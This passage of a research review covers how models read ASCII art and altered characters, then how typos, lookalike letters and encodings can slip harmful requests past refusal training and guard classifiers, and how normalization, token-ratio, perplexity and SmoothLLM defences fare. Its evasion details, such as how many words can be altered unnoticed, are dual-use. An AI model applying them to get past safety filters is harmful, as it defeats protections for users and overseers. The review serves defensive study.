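Chong suspects that tokenization is a major cause of the failures on text, as do Jia and colleagues. Neither tested this by giving a model the same drawing with one character per token. Tokenization can't explain the errors on images, where the rows are aligned.

### When vision models read the characters instead

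When shown a picture built from characters, vision models tend to read the small characters and miss the large shape they form. In *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025) built 100 negative words, such as "BAD", from different kinds of characters. They showed the images to five models and asked whether the emotional tone was positive, neutral or negative. Since none of the small characters were negative, a model should answer "negative" only if it had recognized the large word. The table gives the percentage of "negative" answers.

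| Small characters | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100 | 84 |
| Symbols such as $ and @ | 100 | 0 |
| Digits | 60 | 0 |
| Capital letters | 4 | 0 |
| Positive words | 0 | 0 |
| Positive emojis | 88 | 88 |
| Lines from positive poems | 0 | 0 |

When the small characters were positive words, GPT-4o usually called the image positive. That alone doesn't prove it missed the large word, because a picture of "BAD" made of the word "love" has no obvious emotional tone. The models' explanations are better evidence, since they typically mentioned only the small characters. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o each image next to a plain version of the same word to see if it recognized the word. Its accuracy rose to 55% for capital letters but stayed at zero for poems.

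The emojis are an exception because they also have a clear positive meaning. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat emojis as part of the picture and not as text. They note that the models took 35% longer to respond to emojis, but a longer response time could have many causes.

Blurring the image can make the large shape easier to recognize. When Jia and colleagues reduced the image resolution for a small Qwen2.5-VL model, so that it could no longer make out individual characters, its score on ASCIIEval rose from 34.8% to 52.3%. Open vision models that did better on tests of reading text in images tended to do worse on ASCIIEval. Training a model to read fine print may therefore make it worse at recognizing the overall shape, though a correlation between different models does not establish this.

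The weakness seems to be mostly in the part of the model that processes the image. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned only that part of the Qwen model, its score rose to 75.5%, while fine-tuning only the language part left it at 36.0%. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) also found that training only the vision part worked better than training only the language part, in this case for "squint text", which people can read but vision models miss.

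### One feature for eyes in drawings, code and prose

Despite these scores, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found that Anthropic's Claude models do have useful internal representations of ASCII pictures. They had Claude generate simple smiling faces, some as ASCII art and some in SVG, and removed every comment that named a part of the face. SVG is a format that describes a picture in code as circles, lines and other shapes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku processed the faces, one feature was active on the eyes in both formats. It was also active on descriptions of eyes in several languages.

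The feature depends heavily on what comes before the eyes. It activates on an @ once an underscore and a few slashes have outlined the top of a head, but not on an @ alone. In SVG, it activates on an eye's circle only after a larger circle for the face. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature stopped activating on them. The number of characters on each ASCII line also affected the feature, which suggests that the model uses at least some information about layout.

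When the model processes an eye, it can use only the part of the drawing that comes earlier. This matters more in SVG, where the order of the code often has no effect on the finished picture. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. Moving the nose after the eyes made nose features appear. In another dog, moving the lines for the mouth away from the eyes left a red collar as the strongest match for the "mouth" feature. The model seems to label each shape by what it could plausibly be, given the code so far.

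Tarng and colleagues also steered a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the strength of its features while it was drawing. They gave the model the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a frown, or a straight mouth when the change was weaker. Steering the same feature also turned a smile into a frown in ASCII art. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. These features therefore influence what the model draws. But steering worked better with features that promote particular words in the output, such as "smile", than with features that respond to what is already there, so it is weaker evidence that the "eye" feature helps the model recognize a face.

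The researchers ask readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting. They present selected examples and do not report how often the features miss an eye or respond to something else. They did not study how the model computes the features from the characters.

### Why the features don't guarantee recognition

The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has features that respond to the eyes, nose and mouth of an ASCII face, yet the released model did not read any of Chong's strings correctly. But the tasks are very different. A smiling face is one of the most common ASCII drawings, and Tarng and colleagues used simple faces that Claude had generated. Two @s below a curved outline are enough to suggest eyes, even if the model has only a rough idea of the columns. To tell an ASCII "E" from an "F", the model has to notice whether there is a bottom stroke, and it has to make distinctions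 like this for every letter in the string, in an unfamiliar typeface.

An active feature also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model may have features for eyes and ears but still need to combine them to decide whether a drawing shows a cat or a fox, the kind of choice ASCIIEval requires. Features that respond to short, familiar patterns would also fit the finding that models given drawings as text do better on small ones.

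Shifting some rows of a face a few spaces sideways would help show how much the features depend on layout, because it ruins the picture for a person but keeps most of the characters and their order. If the "eye" feature stayed just as active, it would probably be responding to a familiar sequence of characters. If it weakened as the rows moved out of line, the model would have to be comparing positions across rows.

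## Why safety training may miss altered text

After pretraining, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but on far less text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that this leaves a gap, which they called mismatched generalization. During pretraining, a model learns to read many unusual forms of text, including codes and odd spellings. If its safety training never covered those forms, the model may follow a harmful instruction written in one of them.

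Applied to altered characters, the argument runs as follows:

- A model can recover the meaning of some altered text.
- Its safety training used mostly ordinary text.
- Refusal depends partly on cues that the alteration weakens or delays.
- The model therefore understands some harmful requests without refusing them.

The 2023 results from Wei and colleagues are weaker evidence that altered text alone gets past safety training than the paper's headline figures suggest. The team tested 32 harmful requests by hand. GPT-4 answered about one in plain text and about three when a common encoding hid the request. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none in either form. Much higher rates came from combining several techniques, so they don't show how much the altered text contributed.

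### How much meaning survives

Larger models lose only a few points of accuracy when ordinary questions are written as separate characters. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) checked whether models also understand requests, including harmful ones, that contain typos. They gave three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) 100 prompts, half of them harmful. Each model received every prompt without typos, with a few small errors near the end, and with a typo in every second word.

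A Claude model then compared the replies and judged that, in 94.6% of 594 pairs, the models had understood the altered request the same way as the clean one. When David and colleagues asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama replied that the user probably meant France, and it gave Paris as the answer.

Understanding a request is easier than carrying it out well, and typos lower accuracy on many tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that adding up to five worked examples to the prompt generally improved performance on both clean and misspelled text, but left the difference between them almost unchanged.

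### What the training data cover

The claim about safety data is harder to check. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined the grammar of the data that developers used to train three families of open models after pretraining. They found that 59% to 87% of the user prompts ended in a command rather than a question, depending on the family and the training stage. These figures cover all the training prompts, not just those about safety, and the researchers didn't count misspellings. Still, they show that such data can be far more uniform than the language people use.

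Some safety data are more varied. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that the developers of RealSafe-R1-7B trained it on about 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 prompts designed to get around refusal. Some of those 5,000 prompts may well contain altered characters.

David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical mistakes. Safety data taken from real conversations would therefore include common misspellings, but probably very few words with invisible characters or letters from another alphabet. The argument that safety training may miss altered text is strongest for these rarer alterations.

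### Refusal depends on more than recognizing harm

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two earlier findings that explain how. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls refusal. Removing it stops models from refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues (2025) then separated this direction from one for harmfulness. They found the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction in the tokens that follow it.

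Klerings and colleagues looked for cues other than harm that influence refusal. They took 100 harmful requests written as commands and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms. All 16 models tested answered more of the requests in at least one other form than as commands. The increase ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points, where a request counted as answered if any of ten attempts succeeded.

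A probe trained only on commands separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm. But the probe was right only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result supports the claim that grammar doesn't weaken the harm signal better than it supports the claim that the signal is strong.

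They also found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in one of the other forms. Strengthening random features caused refusals only 18% of the time on average. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests it had answered before. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a combination of harmful content and familiar phrasing.

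To test whether the training data cause this, Klerings and colleagues trained a base Llama model on two different sets of safety examples. When trained only on commands, the model answered 85% of harmful requests in the grammatical form it handled worst. With varied phrasing, that rate fell to 8%, although the rate for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. Repeating the experiment with varied spelling would test this directly for altered characters.

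David and colleagues found that typos changed whether the model refused in 27 of 294 harmful pairs, or 9.2%. In 15 cases the model went from refusing to answering, and in 12 it went the other way. This is some evidence that spelling affects refusal, but the typos made the decision less stable without pushing it much in either direction. The researchers did not test how many decisions would have changed after a harmless rewording.

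Most changes came from the heavier typos. The paper reports rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen in that condition. It appears to present these as changes from refusing to answering, but they probably include changes in both directions, because with about 49 pairs per model they would amount to about 22 changes, more than the total of 15.

### Words as warning signs

Altered spelling could affect refusal by hiding particular words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested how early a model's hidden states show which of ten harm categories a request falls into. A simple classifier applied to the hidden state at the prompt's last token reached an average AUC of 0.903 in the first layer and 0.937 in the best later layer. A single layer can do little more than gather information about which words are present, so much of the signal probably comes from the words themselves.

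Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, describe a more gradual process. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how closely the last hidden state of a prompt pointed in a "harm direction" learned separately for each layer. The value stayed near zero through roughly the first eight layers and then rose steadily for harmful prompts. But their comparison also suggests that individual words matter. A classifier using only the embedding layer reached an average F1 score of 79.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 86.3 for their method, which uses every layer.

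These findings are compatible because early states can contain enough information to classify a request before the model has inferred the user's intent. If a word is split into unfamiliar tokens, that information may be missing until the model has combined the tokens into a word.

### Does the model recover words in time?

This suggests that refusal may depend on how early a model recovers the usual words. If it recovers them early, its later layers should process a harmful request much as if it were spelled normally, and the model should still refuse. But the layers that drive refusal may already have run by the time a model recovers the words late.

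Gemma-2-9B recovers most words early, so they should be available well before the layers where its refusal features have their clearest effects. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied two groups of these features, one for dangerous content and one for requests about the model itself. Their effects were most distinct at layer 20. At layer 31, suppressing the features for dangerous content also changed the wording from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings.

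Llama-3.2-3B looks more vulnerable because it recovers most words late. But words recovered late may not help an attacker, since the model hardly needed them to answer ordinary questions in Yang and colleagues' removal experiment. Timing alone would cause the problem only if the model recovered a word too late to refuse but early enough to use it in the answer. The range of layers where this could happen may be narrow.

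It is also uncertain which layers matter for refusal. Zong and colleagues tested two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, copying weights from the safety-trained model in each pair into a matching model without that training. In both pairs, the MLPs accounted for far more of the refusal behaviour than the attention layers. When they added MLPs in blocks of four layers, their search picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six comparisons.

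This concentration is weak. In a larger test on 100 harmful requests, copying all the MLPs of one model produced 61 refusals, while copying only those in layers 8 to 11 produced 13 and the next-best block produced 11. In the other pair, no single block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. Refusal seems to need many layers working together, so a delay in one part of the network might reduce it without eliminating it.

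In other models, the link to refusal can appear later. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared prompts in three forms. The model's hidden states distinguished the forms from the first layer, but a direction for predicting refusal did not reach an AUC of 0.95 until layer 31 and worked best in layers 50 to 55. A model can thus represent differences in form many layers before they are clearly connected to refusal.

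A model can also begin to refuse after its first token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which some layers seem to detect harm and others to produce the refusal. It reports that adding the harm signal at layer 10 briefly made a refusal more likely, but the effect faded within about two layers. Adding the same signal throughout the reply did produce refusals. A word recovered too late to affect the first token might therefore still lead the model to refuse a few tokens later.

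### A delay along the text

A model can also take several tokens to recover from an alteration. David and colleagues measured how far typos rotate the hidden state, using only typos that did not change the number of tokens. The average angle at the typo was 43° to 56°, and about ten tokens later the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* found that Korean typos shift hidden states in a distinct direction, even when the model answers correctly.

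If refusal depends mainly on tokens after the user's message, this decay may protect it from typos earlier in the text. The effect of an error near the end has fewer tokens over which to fade. The decay could help explain why small errors rarely changed the models' behaviour, but David and colleagues did not test how the position of an error affects refusal.

None of these studies measures word recovery and refusal on the same altered requests, so the timing explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would give a model the same harmful request in standard tokens and as separate characters, and track the recovered words and the harm signal through the layers. Researchers could then copy the words' hidden states from the standard request into the altered one at different layers. If copying restored refusal at early layers but not at late ones, this would support the timing explanation.

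### Three zones

Altered requests can fall into three zones for a given model:

| Zone | Can the model read the text? | How does it respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | No | Confused, off topic or unable to help |
| Understood but mishandled | Yes | Answers a request it would normally refuse |
| Handled normally | Yes | Refuses as it would in ordinary spelling |

A model may fail to answer because it didn't understand the request, rather than because its safety training worked. Wei and colleagues allowed for this by counting unclear responses separately from refusals.

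Greater ability can make the middle zone grow at first. Let *U* be the share of altered harmful requests that a model understands, and *R* the share of those that it refuses. The share in the middle zone is

*M* = *U* × (1 − *R*)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how this share can rise and then fall.

| Model | Understands (*U*) | Refuses if understood (*R*) | Middle zone (*M*) |
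|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Intermediate | 80% | 60% | 32% |
| Strong | 98% | 97% | 3% |

The weak model misses most of the requests. The intermediate model reads many more, but its refusals have not increased as much. The strong model reads nearly all of them and treats them almost like ordinary text.

In a harder version of their encoding test, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of the requests and answered 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses, but it answered 34% of the requests and refused 66%. The more capable GPT-4 could read the encoded requests, which exposed a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to understand them had hidden.

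The evidence that the middle zone later narrows is less direct. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models school science questions as separate characters, accuracy dropped by 24.5 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6.7 points in the 3-billion model and 2.3 points in the 7-billion model. If refusal depends on the words a model recovers, it should also become more reliable in larger models, but the researchers did not test harmful requests.

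Making models larger may not be enough to narrow the middle zone. In three of the eight model families that Klerings and colleagues tested, the larger model was more sensitive to grammatical form than the smaller one. Wei and colleagues also expected scale to create new weaknesses, because a larger model can read more kinds of unusual text. The zone narrows only if safety training or the model's ability to treat different forms alike improves faster than the range of text it can read grows.

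Written reasoning might sometimes help, because a model that first writes out the altered request in normal spelling has ordinary words in its context before it begins its answer. But this works only if the model restores the text correctly and then recognizes that it should refuse.

### Why an alteration works on one model but not another

The boundaries between the zones differ from model to model. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave unclear responses to a simple letter-substitution cipher 62% of the time, and Claude v1.3 did so 91% of the time. One model may understand an altered request but fail to refuse it, while a second can't read it and a third handles it like ordinary text. A new tokenizer or another round of safety training can also move the boundaries.

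Even when a model answers, the answer may not be useful. Wei and colleagues counted any response on the requested topic, whatever its quality. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safety filters, notes that disguising text tends to make the model less capable, although attackers may find ways to reduce this loss. Character-level attacks are therefore unreliable, but they can still do harm because an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one to succeed.

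### When a guard reads less than the model it protects

Many developers add a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. If the main model can read an altered request but the guard can't, the guard may let it through. Wei and colleagues warned of this in 2023 and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

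The main model may still refuse a request that the guard has missed. The request gets through only if both fail, but their failures may not be independent, since the same altered characters can affect both.

David and colleagues measured a similar gap with a probe that detects malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. They set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. At that setting, it detected 97.4% of unedited malicious prompts, but only 85.4% after about three small character edits near the end.

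The altered text affected the model differently from the probe. The table shows the share of replies across all three models that the Claude judge considered equivalent, alongside the change in the Llama probe's detection rate.

| Typing errors | Equivalent replies (%) | Change in detection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few near the end | 82–96 | −12.0 |
| One in every second word | 50–76 | −6.9 |

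The few errors near the end hurt the probe more than the heavier errors did, but the heavier errors changed the models' replies more. The probe read only the last token of the user's message, where nearby errors have the greatest effect. Errors hurt a more complex classifier at the same position about as much, so the problem was mainly the probe's position rather than its simplicity. When the researchers trained a probe to read a later position, after a short fixed text, small errors reduced detection by only 0.6 points, so the information was evidently still in the model.

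A guard that uses the main model's hidden states therefore won't necessarily decode text as well as the model does. Researchers at Anthropic have built prompt classifiers that use these states, mainly to save computation. Such a classifier at least starts from the main model's processing of the text, whereas a separate guard has to decode the text itself.

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared the two approaches on harmful prompts, though not specifically on altered characters. With OLMo2-7B, their method scored 98.4 on a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, compared with 96.9 for the best separate guard. Their table gives scores between 92.1 and 95.8 for the other three models, all below the best guard's, although they write that their method beat every guard on all four. Access to the hidden states can help, but a good separate guard may still do better.

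A guard can also miss harmful content because it sees only part of the conversation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that, in tests, disguised outputs could look harmless to a classifier that read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds that some of these outputs make no sense without the input. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input. A guard may therefore need to see the same context as the main model and be able to read the same characters.

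## How filters and other defences handle altered characters

If a guard can't read altered characters, another program can repair the text before the guard receives it. Some defences look for signs of tampering, and others add random changes to break the attack. All these defences depend on assumptions about what the attacker, the guard or the main model can do with unusual characters.

### Repairing the text

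Normalization depends on the defender knowing which alterations to expect and which characters they replaced. It usually takes several steps, because each step repairs only one kind of change.

| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting invisible characters | Zero-width characters between letters | Lookalike letters |
| Applying a lookalike table | Cyrillic "а" becomes Latin "a" | Lookalikes missing from the table |
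| Converting to NFKC | Full-width "Ａ" becomes "A" | Cyrillic letters, zero-width characters |

Converting text to NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms, replaces special versions of a character, such as full-width or circled letters, with the plain version. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats that as a separate letter from the Latin "a".

These steps take almost no computing time, but they can damage text that nobody has tampered with. NFKC turns x² into x2. A lookalike table can turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop", and "она" (she) into a mixture of two Latin letters and one Cyrillic letter, the kind of word it is meant to repair. A program could convert only words that already mix alphabets, but it would miss the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре".

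Some safety filters have no step for resolving lookalike characters. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes one that relies partly on how similar a prompt is to stored examples, so substituted characters can push the similarity below the detection threshold.

### Cleaning text for AI-text detectors

The most detailed test of normalization concerns AI-text detectors, which judge whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on two collections of English texts, RAID and DetectRL. They set each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human texts as machine-written. Then they altered both the human and the machine-written texts, whereas most earlier tests had altered only one of the two.

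Testing both human and machine-written texts exposed a serious error in one detector, which measures how probable a text's tokens are according to a language model. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters, it caught 95% of the machine-written RAID texts, up from 21%, but it also flagged 98% of the human texts with the same characters. After cleaning, the share of human texts flagged fell back to 1%.

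The table compares three ways of cleaning the RAID texts. The first three rows give the range across the nine detectors, as a percentage of each detector's detection rate on unaltered text.

| | Table of 47 lookalikes | Full Unicode list | Table of 47, with repeated spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100 | 100–102 | 99–100 |
| Lookalikes | 86–104 | 80–105 | 86–103 |
| Extra spaces | 0–92 | 92–101 | 90–100 |
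| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The full Unicode list has 1,861 entries that map to an ordinary Latin letter or symbol. Applying it changed 15.3% of the unaltered RAID texts, compared with 2.8% for the small table. It also maps many characters to the same letter, so a lookalike of capital "I" can be converted to a lowercase "l".

The comparison is a little unfair to the full list. The full-list version also repaired extra spaces, which a lookalike table can't do alone, so it probably removed repeated spaces too. The last column is therefore the better comparison, and there one detector, rather than none, makes more false accusations.

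The small table also had an advantage on RAID, because Shill and Nandi built it to cover the characters that RAID's lookalike attack uses. It reversed 99.3% of the substitutions there but only 61.8% in DetectRL, where the full list reversed 98.0%. A small table is therefore the better choice only if the defender can predict which lookalikes an attacker will use. Even on RAID, this one lacked one Cyrillic version of capital "I" and restored only 31% of the altered texts exactly.

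Normalization can't undo changes made with ordinary characters, such as swapping in synonyms. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the detection rate of Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, fell from 74% to 30%.

### Normalizing the training data

A developer can normalize the texts that a detector is trained on, the texts it later receives, or both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these options for an AI-text detector trained on about 1.5 million English texts. About a third came from RAID, which includes deliberately altered copies. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught in RAID's hidden test, with false alarms limited to 1%.

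| Training texts | Texts at use | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | As received | 79.5 |
| As received | As received | 93.8 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5 |
| As received | Normalized | 96.6 |

Normalizing the training data turns the altered copies back into their originals, and the usual deduplication then deletes them. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 RAID texts. The detector never learns from the altered versions, so it fails if it later receives them un-normalized.

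Normalized training data is less certain to do harm when the developer also normalizes the texts the detector checks, because the gap is then only two points. Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by up to 10.7 points on this measure. But a second set of detectors with some extra features showed a gap of seven points in the same direction, so normalized training data may well do some harm even then.

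Normalizing text when running the detector helped with two of RAID's twelve kinds of text (eleven alterations and the unaltered originals). For the detector trained on unnormalized text, it raised detection from 85.8% to 97.0% for lookalikes and from 73.8% to 97.0% for invisible characters. It made essentially no difference on two other collections without such characters, so it didn't measurably hurt detection on ordinary English. Results could be worse in other languages because the program also strips accents, which would turn the Polish "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard).

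### A safety classifier for Polish

Results for AI-text detectors may not apply to safety filters. AI-text detectors measure style or how predictable the tokens are, and altered characters directly disrupt both. Safety filters are built to detect harmful content, which they may still recognize in altered words.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested normalization on a safety classifier. Their small Polish model outputs yes or no for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier on them with and without a cleaning program, which converts lookalikes, removes stray spaces and repeated letters, and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and genuine numbers unchanged.

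The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the five categories. On unaltered prompts the classifier scored 49.6.

| Alteration | Score before cleaning | Score after cleaning | Changed answers before (%) | Changed answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 47.7 | 49.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | 41.5 | 47.1 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Spaces inside words | 40.9 | 48.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
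| Repeated letters | 29.6 | 47.6 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Missing accents | 48.6 | 48.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Several combined | 34.3 | 42.6 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Average | 40.5 | 47.3 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

Cleaning recovered about three quarters of the average loss. Apart from missing accents, which the program deliberately doesn't restore, it worked least well on the combined alterations. An attacker can combine alterations, so that row may be the most realistic.

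Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because the program reverses alterations they applied themselves. They had also used three of the six alterations, including lookalikes, during training. This may explain why lookalikes changed so few of the classifier's answers, even though they cut the share of machine-written texts caught by two of Shill and Nandi's detectors from almost a quarter to zero. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't measure whether cleaning causes false alarms on safe text.

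### Counting characters per token

Altered text often breaks into many short tokens, and a filter can use this as a warning sign without reading the text. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, proposed a filter that calculates

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags a prompt if the result is below a threshold. The filter assumes that ordinary text consists mostly of strings common enough to have their own tokens. It costs almost nothing, since the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

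For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When a simple cipher replaces every letter with another, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so only the original passes.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including reversed text and text with digits in place of letters. The filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all the texts correctly with the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Only one text in six was ordinary, so it is hard to judge the rate of false alarms from these percentages.

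Zychlinski and Kainan's other results allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. When they compared ordinary prompts with one encoding at a time, each tokenizer's accuracy was the same for four of the five encodings. The simplest explanation is that the filter caught nearly all of those encoded texts and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. Half of the texts in each comparison were ordinary, so an accuracy of 99.4% would mean false alarms on 1.2% of them. By this reasoning, the rate was about 0.4% for Llama's tokenizer, 0.8% for Qwen's and GPT-4o's, and 1.2% for Gemma's. The paper describes no separate test set for the thresholds, so the rates on new prompts could be higher.

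They would probably be higher for some kinds of text. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test code or names separately, but passwords, file hashes and unusual surnames also split into short tokens. A few of these may make little difference in a long prompt, but they could matter in a short prompt that consists mostly of an error code or a list of foreign names.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text has so few characters per token that the filter can't distinguish it from encoded English. To identify such text, Zychlinski and Kainan add the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which usually splits each of these characters into several tokens. They decode each token separately, then divide the total length of the decoded pieces by the length of the original text. For English, this ratio is 1. A three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so its ratio is at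 least 2. This separates Chinese from encoded English, but leaves the filter with no test for altered Chinese. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test other languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Polish or Vietnamese, whose words may also split into shorter tokens than English words do.

The filter is also weak against light alterations. The King passage would need 82 more tokens, or 210 in total, to fall below the threshold. If each altered word added two tokens, an attacker could alter 40 of its 114 words without triggering the filter. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest applying the filter to a few tokens at a time and show one example with a five-token window. They give no error rates for this version, and a single name or product code could easily trigger the filter with a window that short.

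### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a language model finds the text. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. Developers proposed perplexity filters to counter a 2023 attack that automatically searches for a string of odd characters. When an attacker adds this string to a harmful request, the model may answer instead of refusing.

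Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter on five models with about 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests, and the filter caught nearly all of the attack strings. It also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. They considered this too many for a filter that rejects prompts outright, but thought the filter could select prompts for closer inspection.

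Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by searching for strings that also had low perplexity. These strings nearly always got past the filter for whole prompts, but only 20% got past the ten-token version, and by then the attack worked hardly better than the bare request. Shorter strings did better, and with strings of ten tokens, 52% of the attacks worked on the model and 32% got past the ten-token filter. They acknowledge that the defence benefited from the weakness of the search methods available in 2023.

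An attacker can also avoid odd strings. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 public jailbreak prompts in fluent English, such as role-playing scenarios. The filter flagged none of them with any of the six recent open models and five thresholds used. Text with altered characters lies between odd strings and fluent English, since heavily altered text should have high perplexity but text with a few common typos may not.

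### Adding random noise

SmoothLLM adds character errors on purpose. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, developed it after noticing that the attack strings from automatic search are fragile. On two models from 2023, random changes to 10% of a string's characters could lower the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence works in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change some of the characters in each.
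2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Use a separate classifier to judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers from the winning side.

For this to work, the model has to tolerate the noise better than the attack does. The errors must break the attack string while leaving the user's request readable. If *α* is the chance that the model answers one altered copy safely, the chance that the vote among *N* copies comes out safe is

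P(safe) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) × *α*^*t* × (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The table gives the results for ten copies, with a tie counting as safe.

| Safe answers to single copies (%) | Safe votes (%) |
|---|---|
| 80 | 99 |
| 60 | 83 |
| 40 | 37 |
| 20 | 3 |

Voting amplifies whatever the model does with most of the copies. If noise breaks the attack in most of them, the vote almost always produces a safe answer, but if the attack survives in most of them, a harmful answer becomes more likely than it would be with a single attempt.

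This is a problem for requests written in altered characters, which contain no fragile string, only words the model can read despite their odd form. Adding random errors may leave the request just as readable, and the results on typos suggest that such errors can change a refusal into an answer as well as the reverse.

Noise also makes ordinary prompts harder to read. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵). The models in Zhu and colleagues' typo tests lost accuracy with far fewer errors than that. Robey and colleagues found a modest loss on ordinary tasks and showed that choosing settings carefully could reduce it. The defence also multiplies the computation needed, since ten copies require ten answers.

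### Later tests of SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues gave a mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM, assuming that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two older models with 7 billion parameters and found that success declines gradually instead. For one type of change in Llama 2, they fitted the curve

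success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

The attack succeeds 30.5% of the time with no changes and 4.4% of the time after six. Its success rate never falls below 1.3%, so no value of *k* satisfies the original assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead make the weaker assumption that the attack succeeds at most a small share of the time after *k* changes. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on measurements for a particular model and attack.

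Pratap and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM on their fluent jailbreak prompts, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters changed. The average success rate over six models rose slightly, from 13.3% to 15.2%. Four models had refused all 100 prompts without the defence. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, answered 24 prompts without SmoothLLM and 38 with it. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the character changes left the meaning intact but disturbed the surface features that trigger refusal.

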